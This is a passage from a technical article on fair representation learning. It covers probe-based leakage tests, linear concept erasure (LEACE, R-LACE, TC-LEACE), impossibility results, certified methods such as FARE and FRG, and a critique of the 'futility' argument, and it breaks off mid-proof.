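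A probe's score can overstate or understate how much a model has encoded sex. The score may be high because the representation contains occupation, even if it has no separate record of sex. Removing whatever the probe relied on may destroy useful information about occupation and leave part of the record of sex behind, while the lower score suggests that the removal worked. An adversary has the same weakness because it is a probe used to train the model.

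The first kind of error does not arise for a data holder, because a recipient who infers someone's sex from their occupation has still learned it. Any successful probe is therefore a reason not to release R. The second kind of error affects every user of the method.

### What a sound test includes

After the encoder is final, a tester should train new probes from several model families and judge R by the probe that performs best. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks on their tabular data. On COMPAS, with an encoder trained for marginal independence, logistic regression predicted race with an AUROC of 0.52 and the boosted trees with an AUROC of 0.56.

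The probes also have to test the right kind of independence. On the Dutch census data, the strongest probe had an AUROC of only 0.52 after marginal training, but among people with the same label it reached 0.79. A developer who wanted equalised odds would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the 0.52.

Probes need to be tested on data that neither they nor the encoder saw in training, since a flexible probe can memorise the people it trained on. All scans from one patient should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe may predict sex by identifying the patient. Paul and colleagues also trained the same probe on shuffled attribute labels, which shows what score to expect when the representation contains no information about the labels.

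A single training run can give a good result by chance, so researchers have to repeat the whole procedure, including training the encoder, with several random seeds and report an uncertainty interval for each result. With 50 people per group, a probe that guesses at random will have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, so a score of 0.55 is almost no evidence either way. The range narrows to 0.49 to 0.51 with 5,000 people per group.

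For the X-ray models, Parikh and colleagues required the upper limit of the interval to be at most 0.55, after widening the interval to allow for the number of comparisons. None of the 18 representations trained for class-conditional independence passed, and Parikh and colleagues consider the standard unrealistic for medical images. The models' final scores came closer. Under the strongest constraint, probes that predicted sex from these scores among patients with the same label had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52 on both tasks. The upper limits were 0.540 to 0.545 for oedema, which passed, and 0.557 to 0.559 for cardiomegaly, which did not. On a separate set of development images, even the oedema scores failed, with upper limits of 0.563 to 0.591.

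These intervals allow for chance in the sample but not for a better probe that nobody tried.

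## Removal against linear predictors only

A developer can rarely be sure that nobody will find a better probe, except when the probes are linear. Whether a linear probe can predict the group depends only on the average representation in each group, and one matrix formula can make those averages equal. The removal is exact on the data used to compute the matrix, and it doesn't require training an adversary or choosing a weight λ.

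### When no linear probe can succeed

A linear predictor of the group gives each person a score b + w·R, a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in R. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that R *linearly guards* A if no such predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the score. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex. They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the groups have equal means:

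E[R | A = 0] = E[R | A = 1].

Suppose the group means are equal. Then a linear predictor has the same average score in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that score, so always guessing that score does at least as well as the predictor.

Now suppose the means differ, and let s be group 1's share of the population. Under cross-entropy the best constant guess gives everyone a probability s of belonging to group 1. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −Cov(R, A), where

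Cov(R, A) = s(1 − s) · (E[R | A = 1] − E[R | A = 0]).

A small step along the difference in means therefore lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the constant.

Equal means also give a weak form of parity, in which every linear score has the same average in both groups, but decisions based on a cut-off can still differ. Suppose 900 applicants in group 0 have a score of 0.4 and 100 have a score of 0.9, while all 1,000 in group 1 have a score of 0.45. Both averages are 0.45, so a logistic regression predicting group from these scores gives everyone the same probability. Yet a lender who approves scores above 0.42 accepts everyone in group 1 and a tenth of group 0, and guessing an applicant's group from the same cut-off is right 95% of the time. The definition permits this because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

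### The LEACE formula

Mapping everyone to the same point would equalise the means but destroy R. Belrose and colleagues looked for the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change to R. Their answer, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, is

R′ = R − W⁻¹PW(R − m),

where m is the overall mean of R. It works in three steps.

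1. Subtract m and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of R. This *whitens* the data: every direction now has a variance of 1, and the numbers are uncorrelated.
2. Draw the line through the two groups' means in these coordinates. The matrix P keeps only each person's component along that line.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to return this component to the original coordinates, and subtract it from R.

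For two groups whose means differ by δ, the formula becomes

R′ = R − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(R − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The group means of R differ by δ, and so do the group means of the subtracted term, so R′ has the same mean in both groups. Computing the map requires group labels, but it can then be applied to new people without knowing their group.

In a two-dimensional example from Belrose and colleagues, the first number in R is 1 or −1 with equal probability in both groups. The second number is the first plus 1 in group 1 and the first minus 1 in group 0.

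| Group | Original R | Second number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Only the second number differs in mean between the groups, so setting it to zero makes the means equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead uses the first number to reconstruct the part of the second that is unrelated to the group, which reduces the average squared change to 1. Both methods remove all group information in this example, but in general they guarantee only equal means.

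### The adversarial game behind it

LEACE grew out of a restricted form of adversarial training. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, started from a finished representation, let the "encoder" do nothing but delete k directions from it, and required the adversary to be linear:

min over θ, max over P: sum over people of loss(A, g(θᵀPR)).

Here θ holds the adversary's weights, g turns its score into a prediction, and P is a projection that removes k directions. For squared error, they solved the game exactly. The best P removes the direction of the covariance between R and A, which for two groups is the direction of the difference in means. They found no formula for logistic regression, so they approximated the solution with alternating gradient steps and called the method R-LACE. The theorem about equal means later provided a formula, because logistic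 regression also cannot predict A from R when the groups have equal means. In tests by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE was about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

Ravfogel and colleagues also compared their method, R-LACE, with ordinary adversarial debiasing, using short biographies labelled by profession and gender. A classifier identified gender from the embeddings of BERT, a language model, with 99.3% accuracy. After R-LACE deleted one direction from the embeddings, accuracy fell to 52.5%, about what a constant guess achieves, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. They then fine-tuned BERT against a gradient-reversal adversary. The adversary's accuracy ended near chance, but new classifiers still recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy, even when the adversary used in training was linear. Restricting the adversary to linear functions therefore does not solve the problem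 of an encoder that changes during training. R-LACE avoided this problem by leaving the encoder fixed.

### Nonlinear predictors and new people

As in the X-ray comparison, nonlinear probes can succeed where linear ones fail. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, after R-LACE, a small neural network could still tell male-biased from female-biased words with more than 90% accuracy. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit can block every nonlinear predictor and still preserve the rest of R. In the worst case, R could contain A in encrypted form.

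The means are also equal only in the sample that produced the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate what remains for new people. If R has d numbers and the sample has n people, the squared distance between the groups' means, in whitened coordinates, is about

(d − 1) / (n · s(1 − s)),

provided the original difference was large compared with the estimation error. Beyond that, its size does not matter. With 768 numbers, two equal groups and normally distributed data, a linear score along the leftover direction would have an AUROC of about 0.65 after fitting on 10,000 people and 0.55 after fitting on 100,000. An attacker would do somewhat worse, since they would have to estimate that direction from their own data.

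### Equal means overall or within each label

There is a second problem that more data would not fix. The linear version of marginal independence requires equal means between groups overall, while the linear version of class-conditional independence requires them among people with the same label. He and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, R can satisfy both only by losing its linear signal about Y.

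The proof is the same as for full independence, with means in place of probabilities. If both groups have mean μ₁ for Y = 1 and μ₀ for Y = 0, then

E[R | A = 0] − E[R | A = 1] = (π₀ − π₁)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the overall means are equal too, the left side is zero. Since π₀ ≠ π₁, it follows that μ₁ = μ₀, and no linear predictor of Y beats a constant.

For the lender with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, suppose R is the ideal single number Y. LEACE has only one direction to delete, so it maps everyone to 0.35 and no information about repayment survives. If R instead consists of two numbers, Y and A, LEACE deletes one direction and leaves, up to scale, the combination

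Y + 0.3A.

Both groups now average 0.5, as linear guardedness requires. But people in group 0 have values of 0 or 1 and people in group 1 have 0.3 or 1.3, so anyone who looks at the individual values can tell the groups apart. The offset of 0.3 cancels the difference in base rates.

The same offset can harm predictions. It narrows the distance between defaulters in group 1 and good payers in group 0 from 1 to 0.7, and widens the distance between good payers in group 1 and defaulters in group 0 to 1.3. The lender has 400,000 pairs of the first kind and 100,000 of the second. If normally distributed noise blurs the scores so that the AUROC for repayment within each group is 0.90, the offset lowers the overall AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.87.

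### What the label alone reveals

A recipient who knows only Y can still guess the group, as the probe on R = Y did with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. He and colleagues call the best AUROC achievable from the label alone the imputation ceiling:

1/2 + |π₀ − π₁|/2,

which is also 0.65 for the lender. If R is independent of the group given Y, no predictor of A exceeds the ceiling, whether or not it also receives Y. An AUROC above it therefore proves that R adds something beyond the label.

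An overall AUROC below the ceiling does not rule out group information within a label. For example, the number Y + 0.3A, used directly as a score for membership of group 1, has an overall AUROC of 0.60 but an AUROC of 1 among people with the same label. He and colleagues call such information within a label *conditional leakage*.

Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), keeps the LEACE formula but changes which directions P selects. It removes two differences between the groups' means, one among people with Y = 1 and one among people with Y = 0, so it deletes up to two directions. In the lender's two-number example, it deletes A and keeps Y. Fitting the map requires both labels for each person, but a data holder can then apply it to people with neither label.

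### Faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues first tested the two erasers on CelebA, using 85 pairings of a task with a "sensitive" attribute, such as smiling with high cheekbones. The difference in base rates ranged from 0 to 0.68. The embeddings came from four general-purpose image models, and no person appeared in both the fitting and the test data.

After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair. On new people, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among people with the same task label, the stronger of the two attackers averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model, so LEACE left more than 90% of the attackers' original advantage over chance.

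TC-LEACE helped mainly where the association was strong. In the third of the 85 pairs with the largest base-rate differences, LEACE lowered a linear head's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 through errors in comparisons between people from different groups, and TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of that loss. In the third with the smallest differences, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes an extra direction. The planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

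The chest X-ray data, 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand, have a much stronger association. The task is to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the imputation ceiling is 0.886. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

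| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack on all patients falls below the ceiling and looks harmless, but the tube remains fairly easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE leaks about as much within a diagnosis but lowers a linear head's performance by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. Which eraser is better depends on the purpose of the release. He et al. assume that recipients may learn the diagnosis and whatever follows from it. A hospital that wants to hide the tube from someone who sees only the embeddings would prefer LEACE, where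 the attack scores 0.804, to TC-LEACE, where it scores 0.857, though neither offers much protection.

The remaining linear leakage has two sources. A follow-up analysis separated them by fitting the erasers to the same embeddings that the hospital would release. The scores of linear attackers within a diagnosis then fell to 0.50 and 0.48 under TC-LEACE, but reached 0.56 and 0.53 under LEACE, as the proof predicts. With new patients, TC-LEACE leaks because it has only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

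Subtracting each group's mean from its members is a simpler way to equalise the means, but it made the tube easier for a neural network to predict. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the network's AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944. The lender's ideal R = Y shows how this can happen. Subtracting the group means, 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1, turns two values into four, each found in only one group.

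*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, another method for limiting the loss of task signal. SPLINCE equalises the overall means while exactly preserving the covariance between R and Y. For two groups, however, it deletes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear head retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either method. On the X-rays, the AUROC of retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. Any advantage must therefore come from heads that are regularised or not retrained. Since SPLINCE keeps the linear signal about Y and equalises the overall means, the two-line proof also implies that it leaves a difference in means within at least one label.

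### When a linear guarantee is enough

Ravfogel and colleagues advise using linearly erased representations only with linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. A data holder who keeps R and controls a linear head can follow this advice. The guarantee applies most directly when the score itself is the outcome. For example, if a bank sets credit limits with a linear formula on R′, LEACE makes the two groups' average limits equal in the fitting sample, and TC-LEACE makes them equal among people with the same label.

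Yes-or-no decisions need a further check, because groups with equal average scores can have very different approval rates. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that under certain assumptions a two-class logistic head on a guarded representation cannot leak the attribute, but a head with more classes can leak it completely. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0, while half of group 1 scores −1 and the other half scores 1. The means are equal, but a linear head that chooses between "refuse", "refer" and "approve" can refer exactly the members of group 0.

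Retraining the classifier after erasure can also undo some of the benefit. In the biographies test by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE reduced the typical difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the difference went back up to 0.158.

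## Guarantees for new data and unknown tasks

A data holder who releases a representation promises fairness for people who are not yet in the data and for tasks that the recipients will choose. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no informative representation can guarantee fairness for every population and every task. A holder who knows more about the data or restricts the encoder can still give a narrower guarantee.

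### When the applicants change

Parity does not involve the label, so a representation that guarantees it for one task guarantees it for every task on the same population. A change in who applies can break this guarantee. Suppose an encoder records only whether an applicant has a steady job, and half of each group has one, so R is independent of the group. The lender then opens a branch near a factory that hires mostly from group 0. At the new branch, 80% of applicants from group 0 have steady jobs, compared with 50% of those from group 1. A head that approves people with steady jobs now has a parity gap of 0.3, although neither the encoder nor the head has changed.

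Lechner and colleagues showed that every encoder with at least two different outputs has this weakness. If a rule approves some people and rejects others, it must treat some kind of person in group 0 differently from some kind of person in group 1, because otherwise it would treat everyone alike. In a population that contains only these two kinds of people, the parity gap is 1. Adding noise to the encoder can reduce the worst-case gap, but only an encoder that outputs pure noise avoids the problem.

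Most changes are less extreme. If the distribution of R moves by a total variation distance of at most t₀ in group 0 and t₁ in group 1, the triangle inequality gives

new parity gap ≤ TV + t₀ + t₁,

where TV is the distance between the groups before the change. At the new branch the limit is 0 + 0.3 + 0, which the head reaches. But t₀ and t₁ describe future applicants, so past data alone cannot supply them.

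Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. The example is misleading because parity compares rates within groups, so changing the groups' sizes does not affect it. A parity gap appears when the mix of people within a group changes.

### When the task changes

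Equalised odds compares people with the same label, so a guarantee for one prediction task may not hold for another, even for the same people. Suppose an insurer receives the lender's ideal representation, R = Y, and uses it to predict who will make a claim. Half of each group will claim, and within each group claims are independent of repayment. Among the people who will claim, R = 1 for 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. If the insurer predicts a claim whenever R = 1, its equalised-odds gap is 0.3.

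Knowing both labels in advance does not solve the problem. Suppose R allows perfect predictions of two different labels, Y and Y′, and every head on R satisfies equalised odds for both. Lechner and colleagues proved that the groups must then have equal base rates for both labels. To see why, divide each group into four shares:

| | Y′ = 1 | Y′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | a | b |
| Y = 0 | c | d |

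Because R determines both labels, a recipient can use Y′ as a prediction of Y. Equalised odds then requires the ratios a:b and c:d to be the same in both groups. Using Y as a prediction of Y′ requires a:c and b:d to be the same too. All four shares are therefore the same in both groups, and so are the base rates, a + b and a + c. Lechner and colleagues overlook one exception to the theorem. If the labels are exact opposites, such as "will repay" and "will default", a and d are zero and the ratio of b to c can differ between the groups.

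The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every recipient, including one who wants to discriminate. An insurer that received both labels and wanted only accuracy would predict claims from the claims label and satisfy equalised odds. The theorem also assumes perfect predictions, and Lechner and colleagues leave open what a less accurate representation could guarantee. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees of several criteria for unknown tasks, but these guarantees can be exact only when base rates are equal.

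No representation can guarantee equal predictive value when groups have different base rates, even for a single known task. With any representation, a recipient can approve everyone, and the share of approved people in each group who would repay is then that group's base rate.

If a data holder releases a separate representation for each task, recipients can combine them. Lechner and colleagues give an example with eight people in which two yes-or-no features each satisfy equalised odds but together reveal the group. Similarly, a linear probe cannot detect the group when it depends on whether two numbers have matching or opposite signs, even though the two numbers together reveal it.

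### Randomised encoders for a known task

If the holder knows both the population and the task, a guarantee of parity need not cost any accuracy beyond what parity itself costs. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, proved this with an encoder that makes some random choices. Scaled to 800 people, their example is:

| | Applicants | Would repay |
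|---|---|---|
| Group 0, profile 1 | 400 | 300 |
| Group 1, profile 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Group 1, profile 2 | 200 | 0 |

A rule without randomness has to treat all of group 0 alike, so it can satisfy parity only by approving everyone or nobody. Either choice makes 400 errors. The randomised encoder instead assigns "high" to a random half of group 0 and to everyone in group 1 with profile 1, and "low" to the rest. Half of each group is then marked "high", so every head satisfies parity. Approving everyone marked "high" makes 300 errors on average, the fewest possible under parity.

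In general, the encoder ranks the people in each group by their probability of a positive label, cuts both rankings at the same percentiles, and outputs only the band each person falls in. Agarwal and Deshpande give similar constructions for equal false positive rates and for equal true positive rates, but not for both at once.

This construction is at most a partial reply to the impossibility results. It requires the full joint distribution of features, groups and labels, so it does not protect against changes in the applicants or guarantee equal error rates for a label the holder has not seen. The holder also has to draw each person's value once and store it. In the example, redrawing can change the value only for members of group 0, so a recipient who saw both values for one person would know that the person belongs to group 0.

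### Computing the best adversary from exact densities

When the task is unknown but the population is fixed, a guarantee of parity requires a limit on what the best adversary could achieve. That adversary guesses whichever group makes the observed r more likely. With an ordinary network these likelihoods are intractable, because many inputs can lead to the same r. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, therefore give each group its own invertible encoder, fₐ. If pₐ is the density of the inputs in group a, the density of its representations is

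pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(r)) · |det ∂fₐ⁻¹(r)/∂r|,

where the determinant accounts for how the encoder stretches or squeezes the space. From the two densities the holder can evaluate the best adversary and the total variation distance, which limits the parity gap of every head.

In a test with artificial data, group 0 consisted of two clouds of points centred at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 of two clouds centred at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label was positive when both coordinates had the same sign. Flipping both signs of every point in group 1 is a perfect solution, because it places that group's clouds on top of group 0's and leaves every label unchanged. Over 100 random seeds, adversarial training rarely hid group membership, while the flows did so reliably.

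The guarantee is exact only if the holder knows the input densities. Balunović and colleagues estimate them for real data, and in their experiments the resulting bounds also held for adversaries on that data. But if the estimates for the two groups are off by total variation distances of η₀ and η₁, the true distance between the groups can exceed the computed one by η₀ + η₁, because an invertible encoder preserves these distances. With an error of 0.05 in each group, a certificate of 0.02 guarantees only that the true distance is at most 0.12. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) calls the assumption of known densities "quite significant", and *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimating densities with high confidence requires restrictive assumptions about their smoothness.

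### Counting people in a finite number of cells

FARE, short for Fairness with Restricted Encoders, removes the need for densities by allowing only a finite number of outputs. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. The best adversary then only has to know which groups the people in each cell belong to, and the holder can count them:

best balanced accuracy = Σ P(R = r) · max[P(A = 0 | R = r) / 2P(A = 0), P(A = 1 | R = r) / 2P(A = 1)].

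For groups of equal size, the maximum is the majority group's share of the cell. If half of all people are in a cell that is 55% group 0, and the other half are in a cell that is 55% group 1, the best balanced accuracy is 0.55, so no head can have a parity gap above 0.1.

These shares come from a sample, so FARE replaces each with an upper confidence limit. It bounds the groups' sizes with the training data, the make-up of each cell with validation data, and the average over cells with test data. The chances of error in the three steps add up to 5%. The resulting certificate covers every head and holds for any data distribution, provided new people come from the same population as the sample.

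The tree splits the data to separate the labels while keeping the groups mixed, and a weight sets the balance between the two. More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people in each, which widens the confidence limits. On health insurance records with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on one encoder's representation had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.262, and the encoder's certified upper bound on the gap was 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none had a gap above that bound.

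### Testing a finished encoder on held-out data

Luo and colleagues' method, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), allows a more flexible encoder and lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap ε and a failure probability δ.

1. FRG splits the training data. In the experiments, 90% served to build the encoder and 10% to test it.
2. It trains an encoder to preserve the input while keeping an estimated upper limit on the parity gap below ε. An adversary takes one to ten gradient steps for each candidate encoder. Because the search uses the same data repeatedly, FRG can inflate the estimated limit to allow for overfitting.
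3. It freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary on the 90%.
4. It applies this adversary to the held-out 10%, pairs people from group 0 with people from group 1, and records the difference in the adversary's output for each pair.
5. It computes a confidence interval for the average difference, with a chance of error of δ/2 on each side. If both ends lie between −ε and ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

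FRG does not try a second encoder on the same held-out data, since with enough attempts an unfair encoder would pass by chance.

The adversary's task rests on an identity. For any yes-or-no prediction,

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A).

Let s be group 1's share of the population, and let q₀ and q₁ be the rates of positive predictions in the two groups. The average of ŶA is sq₁, and the average of Ŷ is sq₁ + (1 − s)q₀. The covariance is therefore

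sq₁ − s[sq₁ + (1 − s)q₀] = s(1 − s)(q₁ − q₀),

and s(1 − s) is the variance of A. For the lender that approves 45% of group 0 and 24% of group 1, the covariance is −0.0525 and the variance is 0.25, which gives the gap of 0.21. The recipient who could cause the largest parity gap is thus the one whose predictions covary most with the group, so FRG approximates this recipient by training a classifier to predict A. When the groups differ in size, the classifier's cut-off has to reflect their shares, as in the two-valued example of Madras and colleagues.

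### What one certificate covers

Suppose the held-out data provide 2,000 pairs, the adversary's observed gap is 0.03, and the holder wants 90% confidence. Each pair contributes a difference of −1, 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than t is at most exp(−2,000t²/2). Setting this equal to δ/2 = 0.05 gives

t = √(2 ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.055.

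The upper limit is about 0.085, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.12 and fails if ε is 0.08. Luo and colleagues use Student's t-test instead, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. If the adversary assigns about half of all people to each group, the t-test lowers the limit to about 0.056.

Both figures apply only to the adversary used in the test. If another classifier could reach a gap of 0.20 on the same representation, the promise to recipients would be false even though the calculation was correct. Luo and colleagues state that their theorem assumes an optimal adversary, which they approximate in practice with a trained one, so the result still reflects the performance of a single adversary.

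Testing more adversaries raises the Hoeffding limit only slightly. With ten of them, the holder divides δ by ten, and if the largest observed gap is still 0.03, the limit rises from 0.085 to about 0.103. This limit does not cover an adversary that nobody trained. The bounds based on mutual information would avoid the premise, but they are usually too loose to help.

The 90% guarantee also applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that end in "No Solution Found", so at most one run in ten may release an encoder that breaks the limit. If most runs ended without a solution, unfair encoders could make up much more than a tenth of those released.

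Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six methods: LAFTR; FARE; the method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, which uses a separate adversary for each label; the information-based method of Gupta and colleagues; and two others that limit mutual information, ICVAE and LMIFR. They used the Adult dataset, Californian census records, and health insurance records. They trained every method on 20 randomly drawn training sets for each of several values of ε, with δ = 0.1.

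FRG kept the parity gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and released an encoder in at least 90%. FARE also met the limits reliably, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε and its predictions tended to be less accurate. ICVAE met the limits for the main task on Adult and the health records, also with lower accuracy. The other four methods, including LAFTR, broke the limits, and did so even more often when the recipient's task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself.

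Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, because even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The experiments also measured the worst case with trained adversaries, so they could not reveal a leak that such adversaries miss. FARE's certificates are larger partly because they give a stronger guarantee, one that holds against every head.

The results of Lechner and colleagues limit both methods. Both require future applicants to resemble the sample, and both can extend their certificates to equalised odds only by testing within each label, which requires the task's labels.

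### Representations that serve only one task

A fairness certificate is of little use if recipients can't use the representation. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that the usual way of evaluating these methods gives good scores to such representations. Most papers train an encoder with the labels of one task, then report accuracy and fairness on that task. If a head g makes the predictions, the holder could replace R with the single yes-or-no value g(R) without changing either reported figure.

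Replacing the representation with a single yes-or-no value would look safer because the holder could easily check the worst case. Only four decision rules can be based on such a value: approve everyone, approve nobody, follow the value, or reverse it. But the value would be almost useless for any task other than the one it was made for, and a holder who knows the only task in advance could train a fair classifier for it instead.

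To test for this, Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark called TransFair from census and health insurance records. Each dataset has one task whose labels are available in training and four whose labels the encoder never sees. The unseen labels match the known one for 55% to 86% of people in the census data and 50% to 70% in the health data. They chose moderately difficult tasks on which ordinary models have a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5, so that there is some unfairness to remove.

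Existing methods did reasonably well on unseen tasks that resembled the known one and worse on the others. Some representations led to larger parity gaps than training without a fairness objective. Methods that relied more on a general objective, such as reconstructing the input, transferred better on average and often outperformed methods that rank higher under the usual evaluation.

The certified method FARE shows the same difficulty. Jovanović and colleagues reused its representations for five unseen health tasks. FARE could reduce the observed parity gap to 0.05 on every task, while each of three rivals failed to do so on at least one. But when the limit was loosened to 0.20, a rival was more accurate on all five tasks, by up to 5.6 percentage points. For the FARE representations with an observed gap of at most 0.05, the certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.57, so another recipient might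 have found much larger gaps.

Training a representation on several tasks at once can make it more widely useful. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) does this and requires every component of the representation to satisfy parity on each training task. FRG can instead train without labels. On Adult and the health records, adding labels for the main task improved its predictions only slightly, which supports using general objectives.

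Luo and colleagues also tested transfer directly, but on only one ordinary unseen task, predicting age from the health records with sex as the sensitive attribute. LAFTR, ICVAE and LMIFR exceeded the parity limit more often on this task than on the main one, and most methods trained with the main task's labels were among the least accurate at predicting age. Matsui Smola and Smola still describe choosing the best features for a family of tasks as an open problem.

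## Why debiasing cannot help when test data match training data

A hospital that builds its own scan reader wants the model to find more disease in the patients it serves worst, and usually measures this on data randomly held out from the training dataset. Jones and colleagues call fair representation learning futile for this purpose. They argue that when test data come from the same distribution as training data, no representation can both remove group information that ordinary training would have kept and preserve everything useful for the task. Several steps of their proof can fail, but a shorter argument reaches the same conclusion.

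### The futility argument

The proof starts by splitting the input into two sets of features, X_C and X_A. Each person has an underlying condition C, which the label Y records, perhaps with errors. This condition causes X_C, and group membership causes X_A. In the skin lesion example, X_C might be the pixels of the lesion and X_A the pigmentation of the skin.

Jones and colleagues call a distribution *unbiased* if X_A adds nothing to a prediction based on X_C:

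P(Y | X_C, X_A) = P(Y | X_C).

They name three differences between groups that can break this condition. The outcome being predicted may look different in the two groups (a presentation disparity), it may be more common in one of them (a prevalence disparity), or annotators may label the groups by different standards (an annotation disparity). The lender's data have a prevalence disparity, because repayment is more common in group 0. Suppose X_C is a credit check that passes the same people the lender approves under equalised odds. A pass is then stronger evidence of repayment in group 0 than in group 1, so a feature that reveals the group improves the prediction.

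Two definitions describe what debiasing should achieve. It is *effective* if, on the training data, it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept:

I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_fair) = 0.

It is *harmless* if, on the test data, the fair representation is as informative about the label as the whole input:

I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X).

Jones and colleagues also assume that ordinary training produces a model that uses all the features needed to predict Y and no others, as it might with unlimited data. Their argument has four steps.

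1. A fair representation depends on X_C only. X_A varies with the group, so an encoder that used it would pass on group information.
2. An ordinary representation is independent of A exactly when the training data are unbiased. On unbiased data the model needs only X_C, and on biased data it also uses X_A.
3. If debiasing is effective, the training data are biased. Otherwise the ordinary representation would have contained nothing to remove.
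4. If debiasing is harmless, the test data are unbiased. By the chain rule, I(Y; X) = I(Y; X_C) + I(Y; X_A | X_C). A representation that depends on X_C only can carry at most the first term, so the second must be zero, which is the definition of unbiased data.

Debiasing that is both effective and harmless therefore needs biased training data and unbiased test data. Both conditions cannot hold if the training and test data have the same distribution. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture or on how the encoder achieves independence.

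### Counterexamples to the steps

Suppose the lender's files contain a feature X_C that records exactly who would repay and a feature X_A that reveals the group. X_C determines the label, so X_A adds no information about it, and the data count as unbiased even though the two groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Ordinary training reaches R = Y, which carries some information about the group because the base rates differ. This contradicts steps 2 and 3.

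The same files are a counterexample to the claim that a fair representation depends only on X_C. The lender's three-valued representation ("yes", "unclear" and "no") is independent of the group and keeps about 0.44 of the 0.65 nats of information about repayment. Its encoder has to read X_A to cancel the difference in base rates that X_C carries. An encoder that reads only X_C must either treat everyone alike, which makes the representation useless, or treat payers and non-payers differently, which reveals the group.

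Step 4 does not hold for all data. Suppose creditworthiness has the same distribution in both groups, but a credit bureau adds 50 points to the score of everyone in group 1. At any given score, applicants in group 0 are then more likely to repay, so knowing the group improves the prediction and the data are biased. The best prediction depends on the score minus 50A, where A is the group (0 or 1). This corrected score has the same distribution in both groups and keeps all the information about repayment, so using it is fair and does not reduce accuracy on the biased data.

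Debiasing gains nothing over ordinary training in either case. With unequal base rates, the three-valued representation loses about 0.21 nats that ordinary training keeps. With the inflated scores, ordinary training already learns to subtract the 50 points because doing so gives the best predictions.

### A shorter proof

The following proof is not in the paper by Jones and colleagues. It does not require the split into X_C and X_A or any causal assumption.

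Suppose a representation R, computed from X, is harmless. The chain rule gives

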